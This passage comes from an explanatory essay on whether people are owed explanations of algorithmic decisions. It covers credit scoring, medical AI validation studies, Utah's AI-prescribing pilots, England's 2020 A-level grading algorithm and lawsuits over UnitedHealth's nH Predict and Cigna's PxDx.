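Even the cheap letter may not need to explain the model, since Ana could spot someone else's missed payment in a list of the data the lender used. Karlan and Kugelberg are right that an explanation is not the best remedy for that kind of mistake. But the list would not help her if the data were correct and the lender had applied an indefensible rule to them.

### Whether people can use what they get

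*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* also reports an objection by Grote and Paulo, who argue that lay people cannot make real use of algorithmic explanations. Interpreting one correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and most people do not have both. Ana, for example, misread her Shapley values. Vredenburgh's second premise requires that an explanation put people in a position to advocate for themselves, and if Grote and Paulo are right, it does not.

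One reply is to choose explanations that suit the reader. Sometime between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently, so most adults can follow a counterfactual. Another is to leave the difficult part to experts. Specialists could check that a model is reliable and assure the public that it is, much as people rely on scientists without repeating their experiments. Vredenburgh proposes free experts who would work on behalf of individuals. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that cited "failure to cooperate" but no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

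Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that people become dependent on someone else whether a government agency discloses the details of a model or gives them counterfactuals. Citizens need experts to interpret the details, and those experts, who often work for the companies that design such tools, can decide what to emphasise and what to leave out. Counterfactuals are easier to understand, but they give the agency power over the people who follow them. If a child-protection system told parents they could keep their child if they gave up alcohol or moved house, they would have little choice but to comply, even if they could not see how the advice was connected to the child's safety. The advice would also imply that the problem lay with them and not with the rule.

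Pamuk accepts that correct counterfactuals help people get what they want, and calls the result "empowering subjection", a phrase she takes from Arash Abizadeh. She objects to the further claim that explanations reduce the power of institutions over people. She says that a complete set of counterfactuals need not be a problem. Ana's simplified case has only eight combinations, few enough to fit on a postcard. A realistic model has many thousands, so someone would have to choose which to send Ana and could steer her by that choice.

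Vredenburgh can reply that not all dependence is equally bad. Her experts resemble caseworkers and union representatives, who sometimes advocate for the people they advise, and Ana would have more reason to rely on such a person than on the model's vendor. Pamuk would still want officials to justify the whole system in public by explaining why it optimises a particular measure, how well it does so and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. Citizens would judge these explanations by standards they had settled politically. A private lender does not answer to voters, so a regulator would have to demand the explanations on their behalf.

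### The double standard

Vaassen credits Zerilli and colleagues (2019) with the objection that human decision-makers and bureaucracies can be as complex and mysterious as AI systems. A hiring committee can tell a candidate that the references were unconvincing, but it doesn't explain the brain processes behind that judgment. Demanding to see a machine's inner workings therefore applies a double standard, and meeting that demand may require deployers to give up a more accurate model.

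People give reasons for their decisions, but these are unreliable accounts of what moved them. A loan officer may form a view within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then sincerely cite the applicant's finances. People often misjudge their own motives and are good at inventing respectable reasons afterwards. They can also be prejudiced without knowing it, and professional training offers limited protection. Psychological research suggests that prejudicial publicity before a trial affects judges in much the same way as jurors, although most judges try hard to be impartial. A judge may also settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent.

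This does not exempt machines from explanation. People usually accept a short statement of the main factors from a human decision-maker, so by the same standard they should accept one from the deployer of a machine. The objection works against demands to inspect every internal step of a model, but not against Vredenburgh's right, which already covers human institutions. Nor does it work against Vaassen, who asks humans and machines alike for reliable patterns that link inputs to results. Those patterns could reveal that a committee marks down candidates with foreign-sounding names, even if its members sincerely deny it.

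Other philosophers defend a higher standard for machines, and Taylor names Günther and Kasirzadeh among them. One possible reason is scale. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers, and five are unreasonably harsh on short credit histories. An applicant who sees an officer at random has a one in twenty chance of meeting a harsh one and can try again with someone else. If the bank replaces all the officers with a single model that has the same fault, every applicant with a short history is treated too harshly, and trying another branch will not help. If other banks buy the model, changing banks will not help either. Vredenburgh makes the related point that people have less need of a personal explanation of any one scoring model when lenders use a variety of them.

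However, uniformity makes a fault easier to find, since an auditor can test one model more easily than 100 people. Scale is a good reason to test models more thoroughly than individual employees, but it does not by itself show that each applicant should receive a fuller explanation.

A second ground is that people can respond to a human decision-maker. Ana could ask a loan officer whether a letter from her bank would make a difference, and the officer could reconsider on the spot. Pamuk argues that this kind of personal contact gives people some protection against the state, and that automation removes it. She adds that an algorithm's advice is less likely to make sense to the people who have to follow it. Following it also reinforces the patterns the algorithm relies on, which makes the system harder to reform.

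People can also take responsibility for the reasons they give. If an officer tells Ana that the missed payment was decisive, she can complain when a similar applicant with a missed payment gets the loan. The officer is bound by that reason even if it wasn't what prompted the decision, so giving reasons still has this value despite the psychological evidence. But the lender can make the same commitment about its model, so this is an argument for having someone answer for the decision, whether a person or a model made it.

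That person may need an explanation too. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a human who acts on a system's recommendation can be responsible for the decision only if an explanation of the recommendation is available. The paper favours explanations that give reasons. On this argument, the loan officer has the first claim to an explanation, and Ana benefits because the officer can then answer to her.

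Generative AI makes it easier to produce reasons without anyone taking responsibility for them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how AI could give overworked decision-makers a recommendation and reasons that they could approve without scrutiny. It asks whether thinking is a duty that decision-makers may not delegate. If it is, a well-reasoned letter from a lender does not fulfil that duty when nobody there has thought about what it says.

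### What each argument would entitle Ana to

The arguments differ in what the lender would have to provide, and only some would require it to explain what it based the decision on.

| Argument | What Ana could claim if it is sound | What the account covers |
|---|---|---|
| Informed self-advocacy | The main rules, the reasons for them, what generally helps people to meet them, and free expert help | The basis |
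| Continuing consent | How the lender has used her data and, if it has wronged her, what happened and who must put it right | The decision, and the use of her data |
| Autonomy | Reliable ways to affect the result, in time to act on them | The decision, including possible future ones |
| Legitimacy | What the system is for, by what authority the lender uses it, and how to challenge it | The institution |
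| Due consideration | Proper treatment of her evidence and interests, with an explanation only where that requires one | Mainly the lender's own grasp of the basis |

XAI comes closest to satisfying the argument from autonomy, because Ana can learn from counterfactuals what would change her result. It could also supply part of a remedial explanation under the argument from consent. For the other arguments, the lender would have to explain why it predicts repayment, why it refuses applicants below 0.74 and who approved those choices. No method that examines only the model can provide this information. A letter listing her utilisation, short history and missed payment would therefore give Ana some of what Vaassen thinks she needs, but very little of what Vredenburgh or Lazar would require.

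## Whether proven accuracy can replace an explanation in medicine

Doctors often prescribe treatments that nobody can fully explain. They gave patients aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge opaque models in the same way. In his view, doctors may rely on a model whose results they cannot explain if careful testing shows that it diagnoses a disease more accurately than the alternatives.

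London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where theory is complete enough for an engineer to explain why a bridge will stand. Medical theories are much less complete, and plausible ones have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. About half the drugs that reach the last phase of trials fail, despite the theories behind them. Doctors also rely on associations they cannot put into words when they adapt trial results to an individual patient.

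He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85, a hospital that chooses the readable one leaves five more of every 100 cancers undiagnosed.

The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a test on stored scans shows only that a model can predict their labels. A model's inputs also change with the scanners, record-keeping and patients, whereas a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital. London's own proposals address much of the problem. He would restrict each model to tasks researchers have validated it for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from several places and compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and audits would continue after hospitals adopted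 it.

### What makes an opaque process reliable

Computational reliabilism is a philosophical theory of when people may believe the output of a process they cannot follow. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in 2018. *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives true outputs most of the time. On the rival view, which Durán calls transparency, the person also needs evidence of how the algorithm produced the output.

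Nobody can observe reliability directly, so people have to look for signs of it, which Durán calls reliability indicators. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the three types:

- Technical robustness: how well developers designed, implemented and maintained the algorithm.
- Scientific practice: whether the algorithm applies accepted theories, or experts have assessed it against established knowledge.
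- Social construction: the processes through which different communities come to accept the algorithm and its outputs.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes expert debate, stress tests and audits among the social indicators. The paper also counts it as a sign of reliability when a person and an AI system do better together than either alone.

Durán uses "reliability" to mean a tendency to be right, not just a track record. A model that was right in 95 of its last 100 cases is reliable only if it would also usually be right in relevant future cases. Its record is evidence of that, but weaker evidence if the next patients are at a different hospital.

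High accuracy is therefore not enough. Durán's example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the first result was not due to memorisation. Durán still argues that the network's output does not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because facial traits alone cannot support that belief.

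Critics could reject this network without an explanation of how it worked because they knew its only input was a face. But a hospital model may use thousands of items from a patient's record. Someone must find out what the model relies on before experts can compare that with medical knowledge, so checking the scientific indicators may itself require XAI.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, doubt that explainable AI (XAI) can give doctors a reason to trust an algorithm. If a doctor cannot follow a skin cancer classifier, a second program that draws a heatmap of the influential areas only raises the question of why the doctor should trust the second program. This is a fair objection to a post-hoc method that nobody has tested for faithfulness to the classifier. It has less force against a points table that the doctor can read, or against changing one input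 and running the classifier again.

### How researchers found the faults in medical models

If validation can replace explanation, it should catch the faults that matter. In three well-known cases, it caught only some of them.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. But a system that learned readable rules from the same data found that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent those patients home. The team decided not to use the neural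 network, since it could have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone noticing.

Doctors caught the fault because they could read the rule and knew that asthma is dangerous. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, because the rule predicted the outcomes in those records correctly. London instead faults how the model would be used. A model that gives asthmatics a low risk score is right about who dies under standard care, but it should not be used to decide who needs that care. Asking what the model predicted would have exposed this general danger, but the readable rule showed that asthmatics were the patients at risk.

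Better validation exposed a weakness in a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained the network on images from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could identify which system an image came from almost perfectly, so the pneumonia network could score well partly by recognising the hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third. Heatmaps gave a clue to the cause by highlighting the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an image.

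Testing at another hospital can still miss a shortcut that works there too. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee make this point in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Their networks' AUC fell from 0.995 to about 0.70 on outside data, and explanation methods showed that the networks relied partly on text markers and on how patients were positioned. If every hospital X-rayed its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network that recognised portable X-rays would test as accurate at all of them without detecting the disease.

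Neither an accuracy test nor an explanation of individual scores would have helped much in the third case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

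The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A feature attribution would have listed past bills and diagnoses, which look like sensible reasons for a high score. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with patients' health instead of their costs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* calls this check construct validation, because it tests whether a measurable target captures something that can't be measured directly, such as need. A health system could have asked whether costs reflect need as soon as it learned that the algorithm predicted costs. That fact is part of the basis of the decision, and disclosing it doesn't require XAI.

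### Whether explanations help at the bedside

Developers and auditors can spend weeks looking for such faults, but a doctor may have a few minutes to decide about one patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods are much better suited to finding faults than to helping doctors decide about individual patients.

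A heatmap shows which parts of an X-ray influenced a network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the bright patch covers an infected part of the lung, the network may have responded to the infection, to the nearby edge of the heart or to some texture that no doctor would notice. Doctors tend to assume that the network used the same signs they would. The explanation may also be wrong, so the doctor must judge two uncertain outputs instead of one. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend using explanations to find faults and audit models, but relying on thorough validation when treating patients.

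*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. The researchers asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases, and randomly assigned them to see AI predictions with or without explanatory heatmaps. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was over 80.

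Three studies from 2025 compared sound AI advice with and without explanations:

- Angus Nicolson and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well.
- Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas. The explanations used features that dermatologists themselves look for.
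- Sujeong Hur and colleagues, in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, measured how far 63 doctors moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's advice, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it.

| Study | AI advice alone | AI advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, sound model | 2.9 points more accurate than without AI | 4.4 points more accurate |
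| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 11.3 points less accurate than without AI | 9.1 points less accurate |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Average error of 15.7 days, down from 23.5 | 14.3 days |
| Chanda and colleagues | Comparison group | 2.8 points more accurate than with AI alone |
| Hur and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.61 with SHAP; 0.73 with SHAP and a clinical explanation |

Most of the sonographers' improvement came from the prediction. The further gain from explanations was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with them. The dermatologists' result is more encouraging, perhaps because the explanations used dermatologists' vocabulary. Hur and colleagues measured how much doctors accepted the advice, but accepting advice helps patients only when the advice is right.

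The biased models are the more important test because explanations are supposed to help most when a model is wrong. Clinicians who saw heatmaps still lost most of the accuracy that clinicians without them lost, and the difference was not statistically significant. This supports Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts about heatmaps, but not about every kind of explanation. All four studies used images or written cases, so they cannot show whether patients recover better when their doctors see explanations.

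### What patients and clinicians need besides accuracy

Patients can give informed consent to aspirin without knowing how it works, as long as they know its risks, its benefits and the alternatives. By the same standard, they could consent to an AI-supported diagnosis if they knew how often the system is wrong for patients like them.

Patients' values are harder to accommodate. Suppose a model predicts five-year survival of 80% with surgery and 76% with radiotherapy, and therefore recommends surgery. A violinist might prefer radiotherapy if the operation could numb her hand. To decide, she needs to know that the model ranked the treatments by survival alone and that the predicted survival rates were only four points apart. She could not learn either fact from the accuracy of the model's recommendations, or from an attribution listing her age and tumour size.

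Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems surpass doctors, doctors will have a prima facie professional obligation to align their verdicts with the systems'. They see a conflict with patient-centred medicine, because a doctor who follows a black box cannot tell the patient the reasons for its verdict. The problem is worst when a system gives only a verdict. If it also gave survival estimates for both treatments, the violinist and her doctor could weigh them against the risk to her hand, even if nobody could explain how the system calculated them.

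Clinicians also have to justify the treatment they choose, whether or not people have a general right to explanation. Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable diagnosis is necessary but not sufficient to justify treatment. A doctor with good reason to believe that a tumour is malignant must still consider whether treating it would benefit a frail patient.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply directly to the charge of lethal prejudice. In an earlier draft, they point out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and a system that clinicians avoid does not help patients. If doctors act on 80% of the 90 cancers that a black box finds, they treat 72 people. If they act on 95% of the 85 that an interpretable model finds, they treat about 81. Hur and colleagues' results suggest that explanations can increase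 acceptance. But if the model is biased, greater acceptance does more harm, and Jabbour and colleagues found little sign that heatmaps would help doctors notice the bias.

### Utah's staged test of AI prescribing

A pilot in Utah shows how checking an opaque system's decisions in stages might build trust in it. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not prescribe oral drugs or cover severe acne. The treatments are well established, so the main uncertainty is whether the AI chooses the right one for each patient.

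ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

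ASCO AI in Oncology describes more frequent reviews, daily in the second stage and weekly in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions test the system's results and do not require it to explain them.

Sample size limits what each stage can establish. If 3% of patients suffered a serious adverse event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. With 500 patients, there would be the same chance of seeing none if the rate were about 0.6%. If the system issued ten bad prescriptions in a month during the third stage and none caused a reported side effect, a 10% sample of prescriptions would miss all ten about a third of the time.

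Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of safety, because physicians can share the system's mistakes. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The American College of Physicians (ACP) similarly objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others. Out of 1,000 requests, about 65 renewals would have gone ahead too soon without a physician's check.

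Utah has no single standard for how much agreement is enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes another renewal system, from the company Legion, that must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that companies may propose their own safety benchmarks, subject to the state's approval. Nolla's 95% is a choice that somebody has to justify, as is the lender's cutoff of 0.74.

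The state's contract adds legal safeguards to the medical checks. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a twelve-month term for the authorisation and bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. It also states that Utah does not endorse the product.

Outside scrutiny, another of Durán's social indicators, has been less orderly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. TechTarget also quotes Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford,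 warning that companies may change a system significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. If Nolla replaced its model in the third stage, the agreement rates from the first two stages would come from a system that patients no longer used.

Neither pilot has yet shown that patients benefit. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. To meet London's standard, Nolla would have to compare its patients' skin and side effects with those of similar patients under ordinary care. Even a high rate of agreement with physicians cannot replace that comparison.

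## Opacity in university admissions and health insurance

A simple calculation can be as opaque as a neural network to the people it affects if an institution hides part of it or never explains why it should apply to them. England's exam regulator used such a calculation to set school leavers' grades in 2020. In the United States, patients are suing two health insurers over software that they say replaced a doctor's judgment.

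### How England graded A-level students in 2020

Most English university applicants take A-level exams at 18, and universities make offers that depend on the grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled that year's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to submit the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students.

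Teachers were generally optimistic. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calculates that their grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have penalised students at the stricter ones. Because research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades, Ofqual kept the rankings and recalculated most of the grades:

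1. Find the school's grades in the subject over recent years.
2. Adjust them if this year's class did better or worse than earlier classes in its GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teacher's ranking.
4. Move the grade boundaries nationally so that overall results match a national prediction.

For the second step, the predicted percentage of a class that gets a given grade or better is

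P = c + r(q − p),

where c is the percentage of the school's past students who got that grade or better. National data supply q, the percentage expected for a class with this year's GCSE results, and p, the percentage expected for the school's earlier classes. The weight r is the share of students with usable GCSE records, either this year or in the past, whichever is lower.

Take an invented class of 20 at a school where half of the last 60 students got a B or better. This year's students have better GCSE results, so q is 5 percentage points higher than p at grade B. Only 16 of the 20 have usable records, so r is 0.8 and the prediction rises by 4 points, to 54%. With differences of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 3 points for the grades from A* to D, the results before any national adjustment are:

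| | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past students with this grade | 3 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Past students with this grade or better | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Prediction for this year | 5.8% | 22.4% | 54% | 84% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Ranks that receive the grade | 1 | 2–4 | 5–11 | 12–17 | 18–19 | 20 |
| Ranks to which the teacher gave the grade | 1 | 2–6 | 7–14 | 15–19 | 20 | none |

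Eight of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teacher gave them. The student ranked last gets an E instead of a D because the prediction puts 2.6% of the class, or about half a student, below a D, and the method rounds this up to one. The table includes the teacher's grades only for comparison, since the calculation did not use them for a class of this size.

The national results were similar. When Ofqual released them on 13 August 2020, 39.1% of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers' assessments: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three. Ofqual emphasised in its report that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teachers' assessments, but a student who needed two As and a B could lose a university place over a one-grade difference.

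### What the published method left unexplained

Ofqual had tried to be open about the method. In its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), sent 17 days before the results, it told schools that a film and a factsheet gave full details of the statistical model. A technical report of more than 300 pages followed on results day. A school could have redone most of the calculation for a class using its own records and the national tables.

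Even a student who knew the formula could not have applied it to herself. In a large class, a student's rank was the only individual information that affected her grade, and schools were not allowed to tell students their rank before results day.

They also lacked a reason to accept the method. Ofqual had explained why national results should not jump and why the same grade should mean the same at every school. Those are good reasons for controlling how many A grades a school gets, but they do not show that any one student deserved a B. Ofqual even stressed that a student's own GCSE results did not determine the grade, because the method used them only to describe groups, whereas Ana's lender at least scored her on her own record.

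A counterfactual explanation would have been easy to produce: "You would have received an A if earlier students at your school had done better." It would have been true and would have stated exactly what students were objecting to. A letter reproduced in Schools Week (John Dickens, 2021) had warned that students would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit" and that the method would count against improving schools.

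In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, the method put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but these results could not answer the objection. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, explain why averages like this are weak evidence about one person. In their hypothetical example, a system predicts which of 1,000 students will fail physics. It is correct for 93% of them, but only 30 of the 80 students predicted to fail do so. A teacher deciding whom to send to summer school needs to know how certain the prediction is for each student.

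Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades where a school had few students in a subject, because no statistical model can reliably predict grades for very small groups. This exception was statistically sensible, but it made the results look less fair, because small classes are more common in private schools and teachers' grades were usually higher than the model's. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 points at comprehensives.

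After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August. Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs in September that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the original policy. The replacement gave students an individual judgment, but it also brought back differences in how generously schools graded.

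### GRADE and newer admissions tools

From 2013 to 2019, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model called GRADE to help review applications to its PhD programme. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen built GRADE to predict what the admissions committee would decide. They fitted a logistic regression to the committee's past decisions, using information such as grades, test scores, previous universities and the words in recommendation letters. Reviewers saw a score for each applicant and a list of the features that had influenced it most, so they could deal quickly with the clear cases and concentrate on the borderline ones. According to the developers, this cut total reviewing time by at least 74%.

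GRADE was a fairly simple model that came with explanations, but these were for reviewers, not applicants. Applicants would also have learned little from them about whether their scores were justified. If a score was low because of the applicant's previous university, a faithful explanation would identify that as the reason, which would mean that past committees had tended to reject people from there. The committees might have had a good reason or a prejudice, and the model would have learned either equally well. Critics made this objection in 2020, when the department's decision to drop GRADE became public. The department said the system had become too difficult to maintain.

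Some universities now use AI to assess material that used to need a human reader. In 2025, Virginia Tech began using an AI model to score applicants' short essays alongside one human reader. If the two scores differ by more than 2 points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. Caltech introduced an AI interviewer that asks applicants about research projects they have submitted.

Virginia Tech's check can catch the model misreading an essay. But the university trained the model on past essays and the scoring rules, so agreement between the model and a human reader mainly shows that both apply the same standards. A rejected applicant might want to know what those standards reward and how much essays count compared with grades. The university could answer both questions without explaining how the model works.

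### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, it compares the patient with a database of about six million others. Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry. The tool comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's own Medicare coverage.

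Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the algorithm, leaving them to pay for nearly a year of care until he died. They and other families sued in November 2023.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the complaint. Potter explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and the complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 18 reversals cannot show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. They do suggest that some patients who never appealed would have won.

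UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson says that the tool does not make coverage decisions but helps staff tell families and care providers what support a patient may need. The spokesperson says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Evidence from outside the court makes the dispute harder to dismiss. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected 20-day stay, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff would have had almost no room for judgment, though a goal for the average stay would have left more. A Senate investigation also found that UnitedHealth's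 denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The tool may not have caused the increase, since the company may have changed other policies at the same time.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2025, a judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. These included the unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith claims that AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* discusses. The judge allowed two contract claims to continue. They concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

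This question limits what the families can find out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors. The company must also provide records from its AI Review Board. But it may withhold the tool's underlying data, rules, source code and medical guidelines, because the court was not persuaded that they matter to a contract claim. A forecast is based mostly on those items, so the families could win by proving that software replaced doctors and still not learn whether its forecasts were any good.

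In September 2026 the parties were still preparing expert evidence. The Georgetown Litigation Tracker, which lists the main filings up to 18 September, shows no ruling on the merits or on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### The PxDx lawsuit

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", seems to be much simpler. Medical Economics' *Cigna using AI to reject claims, lawsuit charges* (2023) summarises the allegation that PxDx picks out treatments that do not match preset criteria, and that doctors then deny the claims without reviewing them individually. A claim for a test might fail, for instance, because Cigna does not accept the diagnosis on the claim as a reason for that test.

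The lawsuit followed Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (2023), which drew on internal documents and interviews with former executives to report that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. They found more than 300,000 denials in two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The plaintiffs say doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim, according to Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023). At that speed, doctors would have spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 denials.

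Cigna has described PxDx as simple sorting technology that uses no AI and speeds up payments to doctors. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna argued in court that the plaintiffs had no facts to show an "illegal scheme".

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty survived because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. All six plaintiffs failed to state a claim for denial of benefits, but the judge allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The ruling does not establish that Cigna did anything wrong, because at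 this stage a judge mainly considers whether the alleged facts would support a claim.

The case is named after Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose doctor referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. Cigna refused to pay for it. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge accepted Cigna's argument, supported by a statement from one of its doctors, that she and two others lacked standing to claim that Cigna had used PxDx to deny their treatment. Patients could see that Cigna had refused to pay, but not which process had led to the refusal.

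By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) states that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed to finish their arguments about a class action in March 2027, and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027.

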